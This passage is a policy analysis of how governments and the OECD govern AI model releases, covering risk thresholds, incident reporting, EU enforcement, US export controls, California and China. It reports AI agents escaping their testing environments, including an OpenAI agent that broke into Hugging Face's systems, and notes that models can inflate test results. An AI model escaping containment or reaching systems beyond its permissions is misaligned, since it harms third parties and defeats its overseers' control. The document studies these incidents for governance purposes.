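The most useful advice for developers is to post the weights last. A company could offer a model through its servers for three months, watch how people misuse it and then decide whether to allow downloads. The delay would be expensive in a market where the best open model is only about three months behind the closed ones. A rival might also post a similar model in the meantime, and then the marginal risk of the company's release would fall almost to zero.

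## Risk thresholds, capability scales and incident reports

A government that wanted developers to hold back dangerous models would need a way to measure danger and a record of harm from earlier models. The OECD has worked on both by asking experts and the public about thresholds, rating AI's abilities on scales and designing a form for reporting incidents. None of this is a rule for release. The OECD has not proposed a threshold, it built the scales for education and labour policy, and its incident form does not require the model's name.

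### What a threshold can measure

A threshold is a level, chosen in advance, above which a developer must take further steps, such as running more tests, adding safeguards or holding the model back. The table shows the three main kinds. Its example of a risk threshold comes from aviation because regulators have not set one as precise for AI.

| Kind | What it measures | Example | Above the threshold |
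|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Arithmetic operations used to train the model | EU AI Act: 10²⁵ operations | The EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and its provider has extra duties |
| Capability | What the model can do, and whether its safeguards are adequate | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: a "High" score for a dangerous ability | OpenAI commits not to deploy the model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
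| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | US aviation: a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that prevents a safe landing | The manufacturer must change the design |

Computing power is the easiest to measure. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the numbers stored in its weights) and D is the number of tokens in its training text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on the same text needs 1.8 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The developer can calculate this before training starts. But the result is a poor measure of danger, because a small model trained on well-chosen examples of hacking may be better at hacking than a larger general one.

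A developer has to test its model to apply a capability threshold. The Canadian company in the earlier example did this when it checked whether novices could use its model to break into a replica of a hospital's network. To apply a risk threshold, the company would also have to estimate how many real attacks would follow the release and how many patients would die as a result.

Some scientists also propose red lines, which are abilities that no safeguard would make acceptable. In March 2024, a group of Western and Chinese researchers suggested several, including a rule that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

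### What the OECD asked about thresholds

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 27 countries and 16 companies committed to setting risk thresholds. Hardly anyone had worked out what the thresholds should be, and some critics thought that the existing ones for computing power were arbitrary. The OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* opened that July and closed on 1 October. It had six questions:

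- Which publications on the subject are useful?
- How appropriate are thresholds based on computing power?
- What other kinds would be valuable?
- How can governments and companies set thresholds and measure systems against them?
- What should the requirements be for systems that exceed a threshold?
- What else should the OECD keep in mind?

Forty-five people answered. The OECD also invited 379 experts to take a survey, and 166 of them rated at least some of its 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of both.

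The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model exceeds a threshold (average score 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and objected less strongly to governments doing so alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include both, along with academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

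In the consultation, 25 participants called computing power an imperfect proxy for risk, while 19 valued it as a way to pick out models for evaluation before release. Most of those who discussed it wanted to combine it with other thresholds. Survey respondents from the private sector slightly opposed using it to identify models that need further scrutiny (−0.17), whereas the others supported this (0.79). Private-sector respondents also opposed separate thresholds for open models (−0.42), which the others supported (0.52). Companies that publish open models have an obvious interest in this question, but only about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, and not all of them worked for AI developers.

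The most important result for model release is the average score of 0.00 that experts gave to a strict rule, "if an AI system exceeds a risk threshold, it may not be deployed". Support was lukewarm mainly because methods for estimating risk are unreliable. Experts were more willing to stop a model because of its capabilities. They supported pausing development and deployment when a model exceeds a capability threshold and the company lacks adequate safeguards (0.83), and supported a pause more strongly when a model crosses a red line (1.27). But they also agreed that nobody yet knows which safeguards are adequate for which capabilities (1.13), so the capability-threshold rule would also be hard to apply.

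The survey may exaggerate support for thresholds, since it had no question about whether they were a good idea. Some of the agreement is also weak evidence of support, because few people would argue for thresholds that are unjustified or impossible to verify.

The OECD has published more discussion since the consultation but no numbers for developers to follow. An expert group heard preliminary results in November 2024, according to the OECD (2025), and the full paper followed in August 2025. In between, the OECD and AISI held a panel at the Paris summit with AI developers and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes the discussion. Participants doubted that AI could copy aviation's one-in-a-billion standard, because the most advanced models are new, change constantly and have many uses. Others pointed out that nuclear power was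 also new when its engineers began discussing thresholds. The comparison is fair, but a reactor has one main purpose and its designers can list most of the ways it might fail. The panel left questions open, including what should happen when a model crosses a threshold.

### Whether the Capability Indicators can measure danger

Setting a capability threshold requires a scale. In June 2025, the OECD released nine such scales, its AI Capability Indicators, after five years of work with more than 50 experts. Each indicator has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and at level 5 AI can match every aspect of the human ability. The table gives the ratings and the main shortcomings from the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, which describes the best systems of November 2024.

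| Domain | Level | What AI could not yet do reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Reason analytically and avoid inventing facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | Perceive social situations well |
| Problem solving | 2 | Solve problems described in ordinary language |
| Creativity | 3 | Match the full range of human creativity |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Evaluate its own knowledge |
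| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Keep learning from its contact with the world |
| Vision | 3 | Cope with large changes in lighting and objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | Handle varied objects in cluttered, changing places |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Complete tasks with several steps |

The experts used test results where these existed and their own judgement elsewhere. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, language and vision have been tested for decades, but social interaction and creativity lack formal tests. The rule for awarding a level is also unclear, because the overview requires a system to have "most aspects" of the level's description, while the methods chapter requires all of them.

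Each rating describes the best AI of any kind, so a developer cannot look up the rating of its own model. The creativity rating is based on AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. The level 2 rating for problem solving is based on older rule-based software, and language models reached only level 1, according to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*.

The OECD planned its first update for the beginning of 2026, but the published report is still a beta version with ratings from November 2024. The experts considered early reasoning models, such as the preview of OpenAI's o1, but left later ones and the agents released in 2025 for the next edition. The ratings therefore badly understate what current language models can do. The team's main new product, *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026), compares the indicators with the requirements of different occupations and finds that AI comes closest to meeting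 those of routine administrative work.

Measuring what AI can do dependably makes sense for an education ministry, because a school cannot rely on a tutor that is right half the time. For a release decision, unreliable abilities matter too. A model that succeeds in one in 500 attempted attacks on hospitals would get no credit on a scale that requires consistent performance, but it could still do great harm.

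The scales also have no indicators for the abilities that worry developers most, such as hacking, designing pathogens and evading human control. A language model could be very dangerous in all three while AI remained at level 2 in physical manipulation, because its user could do the physical work. The OECD suggests that the indicators can help show which levels of performance raise safety concerns, such as autonomy in warfare or health care, but it has not matched any level to a safeguard or a decision about release. To do so, it would need new scales for dangerous abilities, ratings for individual models and updates at least as frequent as major releases.

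### What counts as an incident or a hazard

Tests before release will miss some dangers. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, adds that a model may become dangerous only after release. Governments therefore need to hear about harm when it happens, and they must first agree on what to report.

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) provides the vocabulary. An AI incident is an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm:

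- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* uses the example of a woman deceived by a fake Brad Pitt. Such a scam is an incident once the victim has lost money, but it may still be a hazard if she becomes suspicious and pays nothing.

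The word "plausibly" means reporters don't have to estimate a probability, which makes near misses easier to report, but it also makes the definition very wide. Posting the weights of a model that is good at hacking could plausibly lead to an attack on a hospital, so the release itself might count as a hazard. A regulator that blocked the release of every model meeting this definition would block most powerful models.

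### The reporting form and the monitor

In February 2025 the OECD published a common form for reporting AI incidents, which GPAI had approved in December. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) explain how they chose its contents in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They collected 88 possible criteria from four sources, including an independent database of AI incidents and the OECD's portal for product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 that filled gaps.

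Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the event, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country, the developer and the system's name and version are optional. The name and version are essential for a decision about a model because they identify which model the report concerns.

The leniency is reasonable because the victim of a fake video seldom knows which model produced it. Governments could solve the problem by making details about the model compulsory for developers and optional for everyone else. Perset and colleagues designed the form as a common minimum for voluntary and mandatory reporting, which allows for such changes. They specified what a report contains and left countries to decide how to respond. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for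 Harms from General-Purpose AI*, treat the policy goal as one of seven dimensions of a reporting system. A system meant to trigger model withdrawals would need deadlines and an office with power to act, whereas one meant for research could work without either.

The OECD also runs a public database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to Perset and colleagues, the monitor identifies cases in real time from reputable news outlets, selected by web traffic. It classifies each case by features such as harm, severity, industry and country. The OECD planned to add reports that people submit directly through the new form.

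News coverage is a quick and cheap source that does not depend on companies' cooperation, but it is skewed towards events that make good stories. Newspapers will report a scam involving a film star, but probably not a developer quietly banning a customer for writing phishing emails. The monitor also cannot show how risky a model is, because it counts cases but not uses. If reported incidents double from 10 to 20 while use of a model grows fourfold, the model has become safer per use, assuming that journalists are equally attentive in both periods.

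### A 2026 incident on the form

In autumn 2026, news emerged that AI agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had escaped their testing environments. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026), by Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé, opens with these cases and links to an 8 October entry in the monitor. The table shows how somebody might report one of them on the common form.

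| Item on the form | Likely answer | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to the event | Direct cause, perhaps also human error | An outsider may not know whether staff left a gap |
| Name and version of the system | The agent and the model behind it | Optional, and an unreleased model may have no public name |
| Severity | Hazard or serious hazard, if the agent did no damage | Depends on what the agent could have reached |
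| Type of harm | "Other" | The list has no entry for losing control of a system |
| Breadth of deployment | "Other" | The listed options start with a pilot project, but this agent was still in testing |
| Level of autonomy | High | Depends on how closely staff were watching |
| Action taken | Perhaps stopping the agent | Only the developer is likely to know |

A regulator reading the completed form would learn that an agent escaped. To decide whether the developer may release the model, the regulator would need to know how the agent escaped, how many test runs had gone normally, whether earlier versions had tried to escape and whether the repair worked. The developer could put some of this in the free-text boxes but is not required to. The form lets a developer report what it did afterwards, such as stopping the system or reducing the risk, but has no dedicated item for whether it has released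 the model or still plans to. The item on usage rights distinguishes open-source from restricted licences, which does not help when nobody outside the company can use the model.

Perset and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no guidance on preventing or correcting incidents. They suggest that governments might need further rules to obtain details about causes and safeguards from those with privileged access. For escapes during testing, the developers have that access, and the Hiroshima code only encourages them to share such information.

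### Setting limits without reliable probabilities

Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé argue that traditional risk assessment does not suit many AI risks because it depends on estimates of probability and severity. There is little history to learn from, models change quickly, and their behaviour in tests does not always predict their behaviour in use. If policymakers wait for conclusive data, it may arrive too late to prevent harm.

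An invented example shows how this affects a risk threshold. Suppose the Canadian company will not release a model that it expects to cause more than one death a year. It thinks that 100 to 1,000 criminals would try to use the model against a hospital each year, that 0.1% to 1% of them would succeed, and that a successful attack would kill an average of 0.1 to 1 patients. The low figures multiply to 0.01 deaths a year and the high ones to 10. The threshold lies between the two, so the company cannot tell whether the model exceeds it.

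The threshold would still settle clearer cases. If the low estimate were above one death, the company should hold the model back, and if the high estimate were below one, the company could release it. When the estimates fall on either side of one death, the rule has to specify which estimate counts. This choice matters more than the threshold, and a company that makes it alone will be tempted to use the low estimate. The experts in the OECD's survey strongly agreed that companies may downplay risks to stay within a threshold (1.44).

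Capability thresholds avoid part of the problem. If a company's rule is that novices must not be able to break into the replica network, it doesn't have to predict how many criminals will attack hospitals. Whoever writes the rule still has to judge that this ability is dangerous enough to matter, but a rough judgement is sufficient.

In the OECD's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026), Tiedrich describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests and how they perform in the real world. Drawing on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, she gives two causes: models can produce inflated results, and test environments can differ from real ones. A model can look more dangerous than it is if the test uses a replica hospital with no security staff on duty, or safer than it is if the test relies on a dozen people working for a week, who will find fewer ways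 past its refusals than a million users. The autumn's escapes also raise the problem that a test can itself cause harm if the environment does not contain the agent.

Tiedrich argues that better evaluations would let policymakers decide faster and with more confidence. Until they exist, developers can allow for unreliable tests by setting stricter limits. A company that would consider a 50% success rate among novices intolerable could set its limit at 20%, and lower it further if real users turn out to be more inventive than its testers. Some harmless models would fail as a result.

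Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé favour a different approach, based on a guide that three researchers wrote with support from Mila, an AI institute in Montréal. Besides trying to predict harm, governments could make society less vulnerable to it, stop it from spreading and keep their ability to change course. For example, a hospital that stores backups offline and separates its networks is safer whichever model an attacker uses, and it can do this without first estimating the probability of harm. This is good advice for cyberattacks, but it offers slower and less complete protection against a new pathogen. Many hospitals would also need years to carry it out, so it cannot replace limits on release.

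When a result is close to an uncertain threshold, a company can keep the ability to change course by first offering the model to a few hundred customers on its own servers. If the estimate is wrong, the damage is limited, and the small release provides better evidence for the next decision. The same doubtful result is a reason not to post the weights, because the company could not reliably withdraw them.

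## How voluntary guidance meets binding rules on release

A developer that follows OECD guidance decides for itself what to do about a worrying test result. Several governments can now overrule that decision, using powers that do not come from the OECD or the G7. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models. The European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, and Chinese regulators decide whether a chatbot may be released to the public.

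| Authority | Before a first release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Can demand information; its approval is not necessary | Can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| US federal government | Reviews models under a nominally voluntary framework; can require an export licence | Can require an export licence, which may force a withdrawal |
| California | Requires a public report by the day of release | Can sue for penalties |
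| China | Requires a security assessment and a filing for public services | Can order a service to suspend operation |
| OECD and GPAI | No power | No power |

### What the EU requires of developers

The AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) explains that a provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and makes it available, whether for a fee or free. Every provider must document how it built and tested the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

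The reason Teichmann gives for this exemption is that a developer that posts a model's weights gives up control over how people use them. This is a fair reason to excuse the developer from supervising users but a poor one to excuse it from documenting its tests, since it has to do nearly all of its checking before release. The Act partly addresses this problem, because the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the European Commission describes as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

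When a model reaches the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, or the provider learns that it will, the provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The provider must also evaluate and red-team the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The voluntary Hiroshima code recommends much the same measures, but a developer that ignores the Act can be fined.

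The EU's Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, spells out what these duties involve. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) describes its two tiers, with basic requirements for all providers and safety and security requirements for models with systemic risk. In the second tier, a signatory defines in advance which levels of risk it will accept. It may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it normally sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. If it learns that the model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, it has two days to make an initial report, whereas the Hiroshima code sets no such deadline.

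As a signatory, the Canadian company whose model could help novices break into a hospital's network would have to assess the model's hacking abilities, compare the result with the company's own limit and explain its reasoning to the AI Office. If its filter still let through one attack in 500, the company could argue that the remaining risk was acceptable and launch the model without waiting for a reply. But officials would have the argument in writing and could challenge it afterwards.

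Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. The Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta is the most prominent company that has not signed.

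The Code may provide less legal certainty than promised. In *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, Veale and Quintais (2026) found significant omissions and misstatements in the Code, some of which could leave a company that relies on it in breach of the Act. They also found possible loopholes for non-commercial models, open-source models and models that other companies retrain. Their study covered the duties that apply to all general-purpose AI models, but not the rules on systemic risk, which matter most for a dangerous release.

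### How far the Commission's powers reach

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 91*, it can demand documents if it states its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model and appoint independent experts to help. Christoph notes that the developer may have to give them access through an API or provide source code.

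As a last step, *Article 93* lets the European Commission "request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding.

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a provider that fails to comply with such a request. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet. The Act applies the same maximum to withholding information or access, although Christoph gives 1% for those failures. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any voluntary commitments the company made under the Code of Practice.

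The European Commission's FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogues with developers "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and a report made there could lead to a fine, unlike a complaint to a National Contact Point.

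When a journalist asked the Commission on 11 September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to publicly link recall to specific incidents. The remark was a warning, and the enforcement the Commission has made public so far consists of requests and dialogues.

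Staffing may limit how often it can go further. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect. Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose AI models by 2030. Thirty-six people can read reports from a few dozen developers, but they would struggle to repeat the tests behind those reports every time a company launches a model.

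The Act is also weak on unreleased models, because its definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Zhang Ying argues in *Internet Law Review* (2026) that this makes it uncertain whether the duties to test, secure and report on a model apply while it is still in the laboratory. The duty to notify the Commission begins during development, so officials may know that such a model exists, but they have less certain authority over what the company does with it. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Zhang writes that, according to safety experts who looked into the incident, OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications during tests in May but let training continue.

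### How Anthropic came to withdraw two models

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The Trump administration, which had opposed regulating AI, responded on 2 June with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directed officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

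The order also required officials to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days therefore come before the first limited release, not necessarily before the public launch. The order states that the section containing this framework does not authorise a mandatory licence or preclearance for releasing a model.

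Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm called this use of export controls unprecedented.

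The restriction formally concerned foreigners, but Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* recounts. A company that sells access online cannot easily tell which customers are foreign nationals, which may explain why Americans lost access too. In late June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations. It then lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The models became available again on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

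Outsiders learned little about why the government changed its mind. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Diversion means a product ends up with somebody who should not have it. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

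OpenAI changed a release without receiving such a letter. On 26 June it launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to start that way. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned open access. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an 8 July Axios report that the administration had approved a broad launch.

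### Whether the American system amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who wrote that article, made a similar case on the legal website Lawfare. His *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and lists what remained unclear that October: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner's employer, the Center for American Progress, is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of Trump. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached the same conclusion in June.

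The GPT-5.6 launch is good evidence for this view. OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor when it complied with the government's request. A program is hardly voluntary if a developer that declines has reason to expect an export control. OpenAI may instead have agreed with the officials about the risk, or wanted to keep a large customer happy, but Altman called the restriction "bad news", so it was evidently not his first choice.

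"Licensing" may be too generous a term, because an AI developer in the United States has few of the protections that a drug company has when it applies for a licence. The drug company knows which trials it must run, receives a decision with reasons and can appeal. Officials finished the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in November officials declined to hand over key documents about it, despite having reached an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for the documents.

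The US government has good reasons to keep some details of its tests secret. A published test of hacking ability could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes that the government keep the tests classified but publish a threshold for computing power or capability, so that developers know whether officials will review their model. This would be a large improvement with little risk to security.

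The secrecy matters more because officials have so much discretion. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the order bypasses ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The export controls may have been a justified response to a dangerous model, as Conner concedes, but without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials acted for security reasons or out of hostility to the company. He wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override.

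Open-weight models would be harder to control this way, because American export rules generally exempt software and technology that anyone can obtain. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks the controls can still work, but only at certain chokepoints. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, writes that Supreme Court rulings have also left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models. The power that removed Fable from the market in June would therefore be least useful against open-weight releases, which nobody can reverse.

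### California and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has clearer rules but gives no power to stop a release. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, a total that includes retraining, as Zhang points out. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a policy for managing catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

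Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a large developer. But unlike any OECD instrument, SB 53 lets the state sue a developer for breaking its own policy, for example by skipping external tests it promised to complete before launch. The weakness is that a developer can reduce this risk by promising less. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which partly addresses an area the EU's rules leave uncertain. Zhang reports that an Illinois law goes further by explicitly covering development as well as release and requiring annual outside audits.

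China regulates the launch of AI services to the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI capable of influencing public opinion in China must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. A 2024 technical document set out what the assessment should involve. The company should have at least 500 questions that the model ought to refuse, and the model should refuse at least 95% of them. The company should also have at least 500 questions that the model ought to answer, including some about Chinese politics and history, and the model should refuse no more than 5% of those.

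The OECD and the G7 left out numbers like these. They show that a government can write a release condition that outsiders can check. But many of the questions test for political content that the Communist Party wants to suppress, so a precise rule can still serve a bad purpose. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that China's registration process turned into a licensing regime that gives the government a veto over AI products. It warns that the same could happen in the United States if officials vet models before release. The comparison is a useful caution about secret conditions, though American companies have a much better chance than Chinese companies of winning a lawsuit against their government.

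The Chinese measures do not apply to companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so they do not appear to restrict a developer that posts weights for people abroad.

### How OECD and G7 texts reach binding rules

Voluntary guidance most clearly enters binding rules when lawmakers copy it, as with the definition of an AI system in the EU's AI Act. Lawmakers have also left room for other international texts. Under the Act, the AI Office must take "international approaches" into account when helping to draw up codes of practice. A large developer must explain under SB 53 how it incorporates national and international standards into its safety policy. A developer could cite the Hiroshima code, although "standards" more naturally means technical documents from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

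These openings make influence possible but do not prove it. The EU's duties on testing, incidents and security resemble the G7's Hiroshima code partly because the same governments were working on both in 2023. The European Commission helped negotiate the code while the Act was in its final stages. Either text could have influenced the other, or both could have drawn on developers' own safety policies.

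Japan has followed the G7 most closely. Its AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries issued in April 2024, incorporate the Hiroshima principles and refer developers of advanced systems to the code. A law of May 2025 required the government to prepare guidelines in line with international norms. It lets officials investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, but not impose fines or withdraw a model. Japan has therefore brought almost all of the G7's text into its policy without making it any more binding on developers.

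Procurement could give voluntary guidance more force, because ministries don't need a new law to refuse to buy a model. In May 2025, Japan's Digital Agency published guidelines for ministries that buy generative AI, with a checklist for suppliers. The government could add a detailed Hiroshima report to that checklist.

### What the mapping to EU law measures

Developers can also use the same evidence twice. In June 2026, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) mapped version 2.0 of the Hiroshima reporting framework against both the AI Act and the Code of Practice. The table restates CeSIA's results as shares of all the Hiroshima questions.

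| Relation to EU requirements | Share of Hiroshima questions |
|---|---|
| Same subject, strong or partial alignment | 46% |
| Same subject, weaker alignment | 34% |
| No corresponding EU requirement | 20% |

Many of the questions on research priorities and on using AI for problems such as climate change and health probably have no EU counterpart. The G7 encourages developers to invest in these areas, but the EU does not make such investment a condition of selling a model. Alignment is likely to be weaker where the Hiroshima questions and the EU rules are meant for different readers. A Hiroshima question may concern a whole organisation, including one that only uses AI, while EU officials want documents about a particular model.

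CeSIA's staff, writing for the OECD, present the overlap as good news for companies that already comply with EU law. But a Hiroshima report is much less useful for complying with that law. CeSIA measured how many Hiroshima questions EU law touches and did not measure how many EU duties a Hiroshima report would satisfy. A completed questionnaire does not include the summary of training material, the notification to the Commission or anything that would let officials test the model. Because the answers are public, the company may also have left out the confidential details that a regulator needs most.

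Here the binding rules help the voluntary framework more than it helps them. A developer does the expensive work because it could face a fine, and the OECD receives a shorter version. The shorter version is still useful to readers outside the EU, who cannot see what the company sends to EU regulators.

### What other international efforts expect before a release

Companies made the strongest international promise about releasing models at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies committed to risk thresholds and promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below them. The signatories included Meta and xAI, neither of which has filed a Hiroshima report, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, which is not eligible to file one. But each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody can penalise a company for raising them.

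Governments and companies promised less in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

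Two larger plans are still at an early stage. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

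| Initiative | Who has agreed | Expected before release | When to hold a model back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Risk assessment against published thresholds | When the company cannot keep risks below its own thresholds |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" | No common limit |
| UN framework | Nobody yet | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |
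| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | Independent checks and disclosure of risks | Not yet decided |

Initiatives with a wider intended membership so far contain less about release. The Manchester Compact has one advantage over the Hiroshima process, which is that the G20 includes both China and the United States. The value of independent checks would depend on whether a checker can delay a launch or a company can pay for a report and ignore it. Almost every government can accept Burnham's aim that humans always keep control of AI, but agreeing on who may stop a particular company's model will be much harder.

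### Whether voluntary codes prepare the ground for law or postpone it

Supporters of voluntary codes argue that they help prepare for law by letting companies try out a practice and officials learn what works before legislators make it compulsory. Critics reply that a code lets governments appear active while they delay legislation, and lets companies argue that a law is unnecessary.

California is the strongest example for supporters of voluntary guidance. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety policies in 2023, more companies promised to do so at the Seoul summit in 2024, and SB 53, passed in 2025, made such policies compulsory for large developers. Legislators could point out that leading companies already did most of what the bill required. But developers started the practice, and it spread through the Seoul summit. The OECD's questionnaire probably contributed little, since it appeared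 only in February 2025.

The EU's experience suggests that voluntary codes do not always delay binding rules. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act less than six weeks after the G7 endorsed the Hiroshima code. They had been working on the Act since 2021 and did not need a voluntary code as a reason to finish it.

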